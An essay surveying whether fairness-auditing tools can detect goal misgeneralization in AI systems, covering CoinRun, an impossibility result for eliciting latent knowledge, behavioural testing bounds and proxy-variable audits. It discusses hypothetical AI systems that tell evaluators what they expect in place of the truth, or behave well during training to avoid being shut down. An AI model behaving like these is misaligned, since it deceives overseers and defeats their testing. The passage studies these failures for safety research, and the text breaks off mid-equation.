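# Whether Fairness Tools from Machine Learning Work as Alignment Techniques

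## Goal misgeneralization and the fairness tools that might detect it

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether systems that learn from data treat people fairly, for example when a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers in both fields keep finding the same failure. A model learns to rely on a feature that happened to correlate with the right answer in its training data, and it continues to rely on that feature when the correlation no longer holds.

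*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects several simple examples from earlier work on image classifiers. One team trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies and deliberately chose wolf photographs with snow in them. The classifier then labelled any picture with snow "wolf" and any picture without it "husky", whatever the animal looked like. Another team noticed that their skin-lesion classifier was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. A classifier that supposedly identified criminals by their faces may have detected frowns instead, since critics suggested that the non-criminals in its dataset were smiling.

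Fairness researchers have built tools for finding and removing a model's reliance on features it should not use, such as race or sex. Alignment researchers need similar tools for systems that plan and act, because an incidental feature of the training data can shape the whole goal such a system pursues. How well the existing tools would work for this depends on the assumptions behind each one.

### What goal misgeneralization is

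Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal that only looked like the intended one in training. Shah and colleagues define it by separating what a model can do from what it does. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of extra training, would make it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the model, without any tuning, as performing the corresponding task well. Under these definitions, a model's goal has misgeneralized if the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

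Goal misgeneralization is possible because training data rarely single out one solution. Two versions of a network can score equally well on every training example and still behave differently elsewhere. Which version training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the network's parameters, and on inductive biases, which are a learning method's built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that training can produce a capable agent with the wrong goal whenever that goal would lead to the same actions as the intended one throughout training.

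Alignment researchers distinguish goal misgeneralization from a wrongly specified reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the system learned to circle a cluster of targets without ever finishing the race. The system scored well because the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralization, the reward can be correct, and the system scores badly on it once the situation changes.

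Goal misgeneralization is also different from a loss of ability. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and trained alongside a bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and earned roughly nothing. The agent that followed the wrong bot did far worse than one moving at random, which is why researchers worry more about a competent system with a wrong goal than about a broken one.

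Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put this last distinction into numbers. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with rewards.) They take a recorded sequence of states and actions, τ, and ask how probable it would be under two explanations. Either an agent pursuing some reward function R produced it, or a "device" d did, meaning a fixed policy with no goal:

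p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight that each reward function or device gets before anyone has seen the behaviour. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward in the new setting is low while, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably walked to the square where the target used to be, and 0.07 to a policy that got stuck after its starting square moved. The computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and a useful prior over goals is hard to write down.

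### The CoinRun agent

The standard example comes from the same work and uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Collecting the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

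Success rates alone would not have revealed this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that an agent trained the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. Without the baseline agent's 55.50% for comparison, that rate could be mistaken for partial success. The small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level. These altered levels are distinguishing inputs, situations in which the intended and unintended goals lead to different actions. Adding a few of them to training can help a lot, but developers have to know which ones to add.

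The agent's wrong goal was also unclear. "Run to the end" might mean "move right" or "move to the wall", and ordinary levels cannot distinguish the two. So Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

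The coin has since become a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how a model can become misaligned. Research has moved on to predicting which goals agents will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing the training pipeline is enough to make that prediction, using agents from more than 100 pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

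### The fairness setting and its tools

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the fairness literature to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Race was not among its inputs. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so by that measure the tool treated the groups alike.

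*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses a notation for such cases that has become common. In a loan decision, A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the decision is not supposed to depend. X is the applicant's other features, such as income and address. Y is the true outcome, whether the person repays, and Ŷ is the model's prediction of Y, on which the bank bases its decision. Hiding A from the model does not stop its predictions from depending on A, because X usually contains proxies, variables correlated with A from which a model can infer it.

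Fairness researchers therefore use more elaborate tools. A proxy-variable audit searches a model's inputs, or its inner workings, for variables that stand in for A. Counterfactual fairness requires that, according to a stated causal model, a decision about a person would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. In a paired-input test, an auditor gives the model two inputs that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compares the outputs. A disparate impact test compares outcome rates between groups and flags a rule under which one group does markedly worse even though the rule does not mention the group. Engineers can also try to remove the unwanted variable from the model itself, so that later steps of its computation cannot use it. Dataset documentation starts before training. The people who build a dataset record how they made it, what it contains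 and what it is for, which gives others a chance to spot a misleading correlation.

### How the two problems line up

The elements of a fairness problem have rough counterparts in a goal misgeneralization problem.

| Fairness | Example: a loan | Alignment | Example: CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Race | Unintended cue | The right-hand end of the level |
| Group | Applicants of one race | Context | Levels with the coin at the end, or elsewhere |
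| Biased decision | Refusing someone who would have repaid | Misdirected action | Running past the coin |

There is mathematics behind the middle row. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that a single variable can do both jobs. In fairness research it marks membership of a sensitive group, and in research on unfamiliar data it marks the environment from which an example came. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, carry this through formally. One way to make a model robust is to look for learned features Φ(X) that predict the outcome equally well in every environment E:

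P(Y | Φ(X), E = e₁) = P(Y | Φ(X), E = e₂)

If E is the protected attribute and Φ(X) is a risk score, the condition becomes a known fairness criterion. COMPAS met this criterion, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of reoffending whichever group they belong to.

The analogy with fairness is looser for goal misgeneralization. In a fairness problem, the protected attribute both defines the groups and is what the decision should ignore. In CoinRun, the agent should ignore the end of the level, but the groups are defined by whether the coin is there. Creager and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that the most informative way to split a dataset is by whether the misleading feature agrees with the correct label. They note that this split requires prior knowledge of the feature or a model that already relies on it.

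A bigger gap is that the training data may not include the groups an auditor needs to compare. A bank's records will usually include applicants from every group, though in uneven numbers. Creager and colleagues use one dataset in which a bird's background usually indicates its species. Its smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images, but that is still enough for a comparison. In the original CoinRun training set, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an auditor with full access to the set would have found only one group.

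### Whether fairness problems are alignment problems

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hold that problems of fairness and bias "are fundamentally alignment problems". They consider an AI system misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Wanting an algorithm to choose between job applicants by ability, and to disregard their gender or race, is a complex human goal, and technical work on fairness tries to align the algorithm's decisions with it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the designer to someone drafting a contract, who can never provide for every contingency.

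This seems right as a description of the aim, but it gives limited support to the idea that the tools will transfer. The argument concerns rewards that designers have specified badly, and much unfairness comes from such rewards. If past managers favoured men, a model that learns to imitate their hiring decisions has learned what its designers rewarded. Creager and colleagues themselves warn that new algorithms may be unable to undo unfairness that comes from how people defined a task or collected the data. A misgeneralized goal can arise even when the reward is faultless, so a tool that repairs bad labels may not help.

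The main, more practical reason for doubt is that nobody supplies a list of wrong goals in the way that anti-discrimination law names protected attributes. Hardt and colleagues can list race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status, and their method assumes that someone has specified the protected attribute A and recorded it for every person in the training data. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book a user's dinners with friends, and that keeps pushing restaurants when the user would rather meet by video. The feature that mattered was the absence of a pandemic, which never varied in training, so nobody would have thought of it as a feature. The list of such constants has no obvious end, and Shah and colleagues also mention the absence of a major world war and the availability of cheap clean water.

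Naming the attribute can be difficult in fairness work too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of researchers who removed gender associations from a language model's representations of words. They removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to judge which links are stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning. Conclusions about bias also depend on the choice of attributes and metrics. Still, the researchers knew they were looking for gender, whereas someone auditing a capable agent for a wrong goal may not know what to look for.

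### Four questions for every tool

How much a fairness tool can do about a misgeneralized goal depends on four questions. The most basic is whether someone has to name the unwanted variable beforehand. If so, the tool can confirm an existing suspicion but can't reveal a variable that no one suspects. Confirmation is still useful. In CoinRun, for example, altering 2% of the levels worked because the researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem.

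A fairness tool's result may not hold in new situations. Many fairness criteria, including those of Hardt and colleagues, depend only on the joint statistics of Y, A and Ŷ in the data at hand. Hardt and colleagues prove that different causal structures can produce identical statistics, so no test of this type can tell them apart. The problem is worse for misgeneralized goals because the failure appears only when the data change. The CoinRun agent, for example, appears to seek coins on its training levels.

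Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or in real use, weakens any tool that judges by behaviour alone. A credit-scoring model cannot tell an auditor's query from a customer's. Shah and colleagues, however, describe a hypothetical model that pursues an undesired goal, knows that its designers may shut it down for bad behaviour, and so acts throughout training exactly as a well-behaved model would.

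Finally, a tool that finds a dependence on an input has not necessarily found a goal. The wolf classifier's only fault is its dependence on snow, so revealing that dependence is enough. But an agent's actions depend on many inputs, and most of those dependences are appropriate. The CoinRun agent, for example, has to respond to enemies, pits and walls to get anywhere. An auditor who finds that its movements change when a wall appears still cannot tell whether the agent is heading for the wall, trying to get past it, or using it to judge where the level ends.

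## What can be learned about a system's goal from its behaviour alone

An auditor who can only observe a system has records of its inputs, its actions and the outcomes that followed. Researchers in both fairness and alignment have proved that even complete, error-free records can be insufficient to answer the auditor's main question. Fairness auditors usually want to know why a model treats two groups differently, while alignment auditors want to know what a system will do once its situation changes.

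### Two lenders with the same records

Hardt and colleagues prove the fairness result by constructing two scenarios with different causes but identical statistics. They use continuous features, but the argument also works with small whole numbers. For example, two lenders might each have 90 applicants from group 1, of whom 60 would repay a loan, and 90 from group 2, of whom 30 would.

The first lender looks at applicants' financial records and asks what language they speak at home, which in this example reveals their group exactly. In both groups, two thirds of the people who would repay have a good record, as do one third of those who would default. The most accurate score combines record and language. Applicants with a good record in group 1 have an 80% chance of repaying, and those with a bad record in group 2 have a 20% chance. Applicants with a bad record in group 1 or a good record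 in group 2 have a 50% chance.

The second lender looks only at wealth. Rich applicants repay 80% of the time, middling ones 50% and poor ones 20%, whichever group they belong to. Group 1 has 50 rich and 40 middling applicants, and group 2 has 40 middling and 50 poor ones. Both lenders end up with the same table:

| Group | Score | Applicants | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
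| 1 | 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Any test that uses only group, score and outcome must give both lenders the same result. Both pass the test that COMPAS passed, since people with a score of 50% repay half the time in either group. But they fail equalized odds, the criterion proposed by Hardt and colleagues, which requires people with the same outcome to have the same spread of scores in each group. They fail because two thirds of the repayers in group 1 have the top score, while none in group 2 do.

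Yet the lenders seem to deserve different judgments. The first lender gives a group 2 applicant with a good record the same score as a group 1 applicant with a bad record, because of the language they speak at home. The second applies the same standard to everyone, and the inequality it reflects arose before anyone applied for a loan.

Hardt and colleagues show that even a dataset containing all the features can fit either causal explanation. In the example, each row of the table corresponds to one combination of language and record and to one combination of group and wealth, so an auditor with every column still could not tell which features drove repayment. The auditor would also need outside knowledge of what the features mean, or assumptions about what causes what.

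*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) turns the example into a theorem. No criterion that depends only on the joint statistics can determine, in general, whether a protected attribute influences a prediction by a route that nobody has justified. Statistics can sometimes reveal causal structure under a condition called faithfulness, which roughly means that variables are unrelated only when the causal structure makes them so, and never because effects happen to cancel. The first lender's data break this condition, because group directly affects repayment but has no remaining connection with it among people with the same score. The paper argues that such cases arise naturally when people design predictors. This one arises because a good score already includes everything that group membership reveals about the outcome.

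Hardt and colleagues recommend using their test to find concerns that need further investigation, because a model that passes may still be unfair and one that fails may be fair.

### Why perfect feedback cannot guarantee honesty

Just as the lenders' records are ambiguous about causes in the world, training data can be ambiguous about the model that training produces. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), written by a large team mostly from Google, made "underspecification" a familiar name for this problem.

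*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* works out what this means for honesty. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable system to report what it believes, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable, even if that value is wrong.

The paper's running example is an AI weather reporter that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check an answer about temperature against the report. But they have no measurement of sunshine, so they can only reward answers about sunshine for matching their evaluator's best guess.

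Suppose that the evaluator takes every warm, dry day to be sunny, and that this is correct throughout training. Two quite different agents would then earn full reward. One gives its own best guess about the sunshine. The other predicts the evaluator's verdict and gives that as its answer, which makes it what the paper calls an evaluation simulator. Let D be the agent's answer, E the evaluator's verdict and y* the most probable truth given the weather report. The two agents maximise different quantities:

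Honest agent: U = 1 if D = y*, otherwise 0

Evaluation simulator: Ũ = 1 if D = E, otherwise 0

On every training day E equals y*, so any answer that earns a point under one rule also earns it under the other. Suppose the developers then move the system to a region where warm, dry days without wind are usually overcast. If the agent can work this out and the evaluator can't, the two rules reward different answers on such a day. The honest agent reports clouds, and the simulator reports sunshine.

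The theorem has four main premises. The reward depends only on how the agent's answer compares with the evaluator's best guess. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training. It would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training. The training method is indifferent between all agents that behave optimally in training, so for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The method may therefore produce the evaluation simulator, so no such method is certain to produce an honest agent.

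The paper also assumes that the developers and the agent think about the world in terms of the same variables, that every question has a clear meaning, and that the agent correctly perceives what it observes. These assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. If the evaluator makes mistakes in its feedback during training that the agent can learn to predict, then, under some further technical conditions, every agent that fully maximises the reward is dishonest. Random mistakes do not necessarily have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them.

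The main theorem depends mostly on the premise of indifference, which is that developers know of nothing that favours the honest agent over the simulator. The conclusion that they might get the simulator follows easily from this. Real training methods have inductive biases, which might favour honesty, for instance if reporting a belief is simpler than modelling an evaluator, but might also favour the simulator. The theorem gives no probability for either outcome, so it is a reason not to rely on feedback alone, but it is not evidence that most systems trained this way are dishonest.

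### How the two results compare

| | Lenders | Weather reporter |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer has | Group, score and outcome for every applicant | Answers and correct verdicts throughout training |
| What remains hidden | What caused the scores and outcomes | Which goal the agent learned |
| Where the alternatives differ | In how the same results came about | In what the agent does outside training |
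| What the proof relies on | Numbers that make the statistics match | A training method that could produce either agent |
| What the proof rules out | Any test on these variables that separates the two | Certainty that the agent is honest |

The weather developers have more control than the lenders' auditor, who has to accept the applicants who turned up. They can choose the training situations, the reward and the learning algorithm, but they still get no guarantee. The conclusion about lenders is stronger where it applies, because an auditor with the table above has no statistical evidence favouring either explanation, while the developers might have good reasons to think that one agent is more likely than the other.

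The results also differ in how often their premises hold. The lenders' statistics match because the numbers were chosen that way, and many real datasets would contain some clue to tell the lenders apart. Evaluators who make a mistake somewhere outside training are much more common, especially when the system knows more than they do.

The third row matters most to someone worried about misgeneralized goals. The first lender's records already include any unfair decisions it made, though not the reasons for them, while the weather reporter's training records contain no bad answers to investigate.

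### What further evidence can add

Neither proof applies to an auditor who can run experiments. To tell the lenders apart, the auditor could submit an application twice, changing only the language spoken at home. Only the first lender's score would change. For the weather reporter, a distinguishing input is a day when the evaluator would be wrong but the developers can learn the true weather another way, such as from a sunshine recorder. If they add such days to training and reward the true answer, an agent that imitates the old evaluator loses reward. But the theorem then applies to the improved evaluator if it would also be wrong on some days. Each distinguishing input rules out only some of the possible goals.

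In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far observations narrow the possibilities. They assume that an agent has a causal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment, and that the agent chooses the action with the best expected result. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Doctors then want to use the system for people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

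Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe in training. Under the first, treatment A would work for 20% of the new patients and treatment B for 80%. Under the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. An observer who does not know which model the AI has learned cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

The training data still restrict the AI's expected advantage for B over A to between −0.4 and 0.8, when it could in principle lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Observing the AI in additional environments can narrow the range further. But if the AI learns only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, the training data do not narrow the range at all.

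These figures hold only if the observer knows the AI's goal, which is in doubt when the goal may have misgeneralized. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has adopted its own measure of a patient's health. If that measure is positive in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure is positive, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the relation between the two measures is unknown, the range returns to the full −1 to 1.

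A similar limit has been proved for fairness. Suppose an observer wants to know whether an AI expects its decision to turn out equally well for someone if that person had belonged to another group. If decisions of this type have an average result of 0.7 for the person's actual group, on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference the AI expects could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the average, the range includes zero, so the observer can never tell from behaviour that the AI expects to be unfair. The range is also always one unit wide, so the observer can't tell that the AI expects to be nearly fair either.

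An auditor might also look inside the model, since two classifiers can behave identically but compute their answers differently. Hardt and colleagues' test ignores a model's inner workings, partly because companies often keep them secret. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers only feedback that depends on behaviour, and suggests trying feedback based on a model's internals.

### Measuring the gap with fresh requirements

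Developers may not need certainty. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) offers a probabilistic guarantee that depends on how a tester samples, not on how the system learned. The paper calls its framework Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

In this framework, developers describe what they want as many separate requirements. Each requirement has a way of scoring errors, a distribution of test situations, and a maximum acceptable average error. For a self-driving car, one requirement could concern how closely it imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides with something in hazardous situations. Once the car has met the first requirement, imitating people even more closely does not count further in its favour, so it cannot make up for collisions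 that way.

If r is a system's average error on a requirement and τ is the threshold, both between 0 and 1, then the system's risk R is the average over requirements of

[r − τ]₊²

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The quantity of interest is the gap between all the requirements that developers care about and the ones they used in training:

G = R(all requirements) − R(training requirements)

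A large gap means that the system's success in training gives too favourable a picture. To estimate G to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, the first theorem in the paper uses N fresh requirements and k examples of each:

N = ⌈8 ln(4/δ) / ε²⌉  and  k = ⌈1/ε⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) is about 4.382, so N is 3,505.6 rounded up to 3,506, and k is 10. The tester also needs 3,506 random draws from the training requirements, repeats allowed, with 10 new examples each time. That makes 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. The allowed error of 0.1 has two sources. For each of the two averages, the random choice of requirements contributes at most 0.025, except with probability δ, and judging each requirement on only ten examples contributes at most another 0.025.

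The guarantee applies to any system, however complicated, so the tester does not have to know which of many possible goals the system learned. But the system must stay fixed. If developers change it in response to the results, they need a new sample to test it again. The system must also behave in the test as it would in use, and a model that can tell it is being tested might not.

An accuracy of 0.1 also allows violations well above 0.1, because the formula squares each one. A system that met all its training requirements and exceeded the threshold by 0.3 on every fresh one would have a gap of only 0.09. Reducing ε to 0.01 requires 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a method that needs far fewer examples at high accuracy, but they also prove that in the worst case the number of fresh requirements must still grow in proportion to 1/ε².

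Developers who only want to know whether a system passes can use a smaller check. With 60 fresh requirements and 35 examples of each, or 2,100 examples in total, a system that misses more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing every one. This limits how often bad systems pass, but it doesn't mean that a system that has passed is 95% likely to be good. The check can also miss rare but serious problems. If only 1% of the requirements concern a particular danger, a sample of 60 will include none of them more than half the time. Developers can give such requirements extra weight, but only if they have thought of them.

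All of this depends on having a population of requirements to sample from. A lender has something close to one, because real applicants keep arriving, the law specifies the protected attributes, and the lender eventually sees who repays. For a general-purpose AI system, somebody has to write the requirements. If the designers of the CoinRun training levels had written the requirements with the same habits, all 3,506 might have placed the coin at the far right, and the measured gap would have been close to zero. Logs of user requests would supply realistic situations, but only from the past. For example, logs from 2019 would not have helped test whether an assistant would stop booking restaurant dinners in a pandemic.

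Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements from a description of the intended behaviour and search for missing ones by studying how candidate models fail. They acknowledge that the generator and the system under test might share blind spots, and that a large collection of requirements is of little use if they are near-duplicates. Their framework leaves open how to build a population that faithfully represents what people want.

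Each requirement also needs a score that someone can calculate. The weather developers could draw thousands of fresh questions about sunshine, but if the original evaluator marks the answers, the evaluation simulator will still get full marks. Whoever supplies the requirements needs a method of checking the answers that was not available in training.

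## Proxy-variable audits and the inspection of internal features

An auditor who can inspect a model's internals may be able to answer questions that its behaviour leaves open. For the small models common in lending and advertising, the auditor reads the code and checks whether any step is a proxy for a protected attribute. The steps in a neural network are not labelled, so researchers first have to break the computation into parts that a person can understand.

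### Proxy use as association plus influence

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) starts from a 2012 controversy in which critics attacked the department store Target for inferring from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. A retailer that deletes pregnancy status from its data can still do this, because purchases such as prenatal vitamins are a proxy for pregnancy. It could even hide the practice by sending the same advertisements to non-pregnant customers who never look at advertisements. Pregnancy would then not correlate with who receives them, so a test of the outputs would find nothing. But the program would still contain a step that identifies pregnant customers and acts on the result.

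To find such steps, the auditor splits the program into an intermediate computation, p₁, such as a single condition in a decision tree, and the rest of the program, p₂, which takes the result of p₁ as an input. The auditor repeats this for every intermediate computation and measures two things each time.

The association between the result U and the protected attribute Z is

d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U | Z) + H(Z | U)] / H(U, Z)

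Here H(U | Z) is the uncertainty about U, in bits, that remains for someone who knows Z, and H(U, Z) is the total uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 0 if U and Z are unrelated and 1 if each exactly determines the other.

The influence of the step on the decision is

ι = Pr[ p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′)) ]

where X and X′ are the data of two people picked at random. This is the chance that the decision about one person would change if this step alone received someone else's result.

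The auditor flags every step whose association is at least ε and whose influence is at least δ, two thresholds chosen in advance. A person or body that Datta and colleagues call a "normative judgment oracle" must then decide whether each flagged use is justified, since their algorithm does not make that decision. If the use is judged unjustified, a repair algorithm replaces the step, or some part of the program close to it, with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

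The association measure tests prediction in both directions, from a feature to the protected attribute and from the attribute to the feature. If only the last digit of a postcode reveals race, the whole postcode predicts race, but race does not predict the whole postcode. A step that extracts that digit is therefore a much stronger proxy than the postcode itself. A test by Feldman and colleagues measures only how well the inputs predict the protected attribute. That criterion alone would implicate almost every model, because with enough inputs someone can usually predict any protected attribute.

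### A lending example

Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. In group 1, 90 people live in a northern postcode and 10 in a southern one, and in group 2 the numbers are reversed. In each postcode, 20% of each group's applicants have a low income, 50% a middle income and 30% a high one. The lender's model refuses everyone with a low income, approves everyone with a high income, and approves people with middle incomes only if they live in the north. It also uses the postcode to choose which branch will post the decision letter.

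| Intermediate computation | Association with group | Influence on decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does the applicant live in the north? | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Which income band is the applicant in? | 0 | 0.37 |
| Which branch posts the letter? | 0.36 | 0 |

For the postcode check, H(U | Z) and H(Z | U) are both 0.469 bits and H(U, Z) is 1.469 bits, so the association is 1 − 0.938/1.469, or about 0.36. The check matters only for the half of applicants with middle incomes, and a randomly chosen person's postcode differs from theirs half the time, so the check's influence is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

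With both thresholds at 0.1, the auditor flags only the postcode check. Income affects decisions but is unrelated to group, and the choice of branch is related to group but affects no decision. The thresholds should be set with some care, because an association of 0.36 sounds modest even though postcode correctly predicts group for 90% of applicants.

Because of this check, the model approves 75% of group 1 and 35% of group 2. The lender might defend the check if the loans were mortgages and southern houses often flooded. Without such a defence, the repair would be to treat every applicant as living in the same place, which would equalise the approval rates.

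### What the audit found, and what it requires

Datta and colleagues tested their method on a decision tree trained on census data to predict income without marital status. The audit found that the tree used relationship status, which was nearly the same as marital status. When they deleted that column and retrained, the new tree contained another proxy, made from age, sex and capital losses. Retraining without an input favors substitutes for it, so the auditor has to examine the new model as well.

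Other cases needed more judgement because the numbers could not have settled them. A model that predicted which pupils' grades were likely to suffer used short study time, which was a proxy for drinking alcohol. Datta and colleagues considered this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They were more worried by a model for targeting contraceptive advertisements in Indonesia, in which low education was a proxy for religion.

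The method needs access to the code because of a proof that no definition of proxy use based only on inputs and outputs can meet four requirements proposed for any sensible definition. First, a model that is influenced by the protected attribute uses it. Second, the model still uses the attribute if a calculation that perfectly predicts the attribute takes its place. Third, adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference. Fourth, a model whose inputs are all unrelated to the attribute does not use it. Definitions based only on inputs and outputs fail because the effect of the substituted calculation may cancel out against something else in the model. The drawback of examining the code is that two programs with identical behaviour can be judged differently.

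The algorithm finds every instance of proxy use for the kinds of steps it considers, but it can miss a proxy made up of many weak pieces. The auditor also has to name the protected attribute, obtain data on it, and trust that whoever runs the model is not trying to evade the audit. Datta and colleagues applied the method to linear models, decision trees, random forests and rule lists. They could in principle have written a deep neural network as the same type of program, but it would have been far too large to search.

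### When the proxy stands in for the target

The postcode is a proxy for something the lender's model should ignore. The word "proxy" can also refer to a stand-in for the target, the outcome the model is supposed to predict, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

The best-known example comes from US health care, where commercial algorithms help choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give extra support. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one used nationwide, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The algorithm did not take race as an input. It gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. In a simulation, Obermeyer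 and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This happened because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its makers used as a measure of need. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues say the likely reasons include barriers to getting care and the way patients and doctors interact. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured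 quantity.

An audit for racial proxies might have missed the problem too. The average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients, so the score reveals little about race. A better measure of the target exposed the bias. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Training the same kind of model to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

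The cost label was the fairness equivalent of a misspecified reward, like the points in the boat-racing game, and the algorithm did well at what its developers had asked for. This was not goal misgeneralization, because the fault was in the training signal and was already harming patients like those in the training data. It would have been goal misgeneralization if the developers had trained the algorithm on accurate health records, in a population where cost and health always matched, and it had learned to predict cost anyway. Comparing its scores with patients' health would then not have revealed the problem until the hospital started treating people with worse access to care.

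### Classifiers that behave identically

In 2024 the researcher Samuel Marks posed a simplified form of the alignment problem, which he called discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x in the set

Two classifiers give the same answers on a set of examples but different answers outside it, and only one reaches its answers in the intended way. An auditor has to work out which will be more accurate on the full range of inputs. The auditor may examine the internal activations of both classifiers but may not use any labelled example on which the two disagree. In an easier version of the problem, the auditor may see such examples without the correct answers, and in the harder version, the auditor does not see them at all.

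The honest weather reporter and the evaluation simulator are such a pair, since they give the same answers throughout training. Marks describes a similar pair of classifiers, one that labels statements by whether they are true and another that labels them by whether smart humans think they are true. In another of Marks's examples, the intended classifier detects whether something is still in a vault, while the unintended one depends on what the vault's cameras show. The two agree unless someone tampers with the cameras.

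The proxy audit of Datta and colleagues suggests an approach, because it can distinguish programs that behave in the same way. But it needs meaningful intermediate steps, and individual neurons rarely provide them, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations x as a sum of features:

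x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

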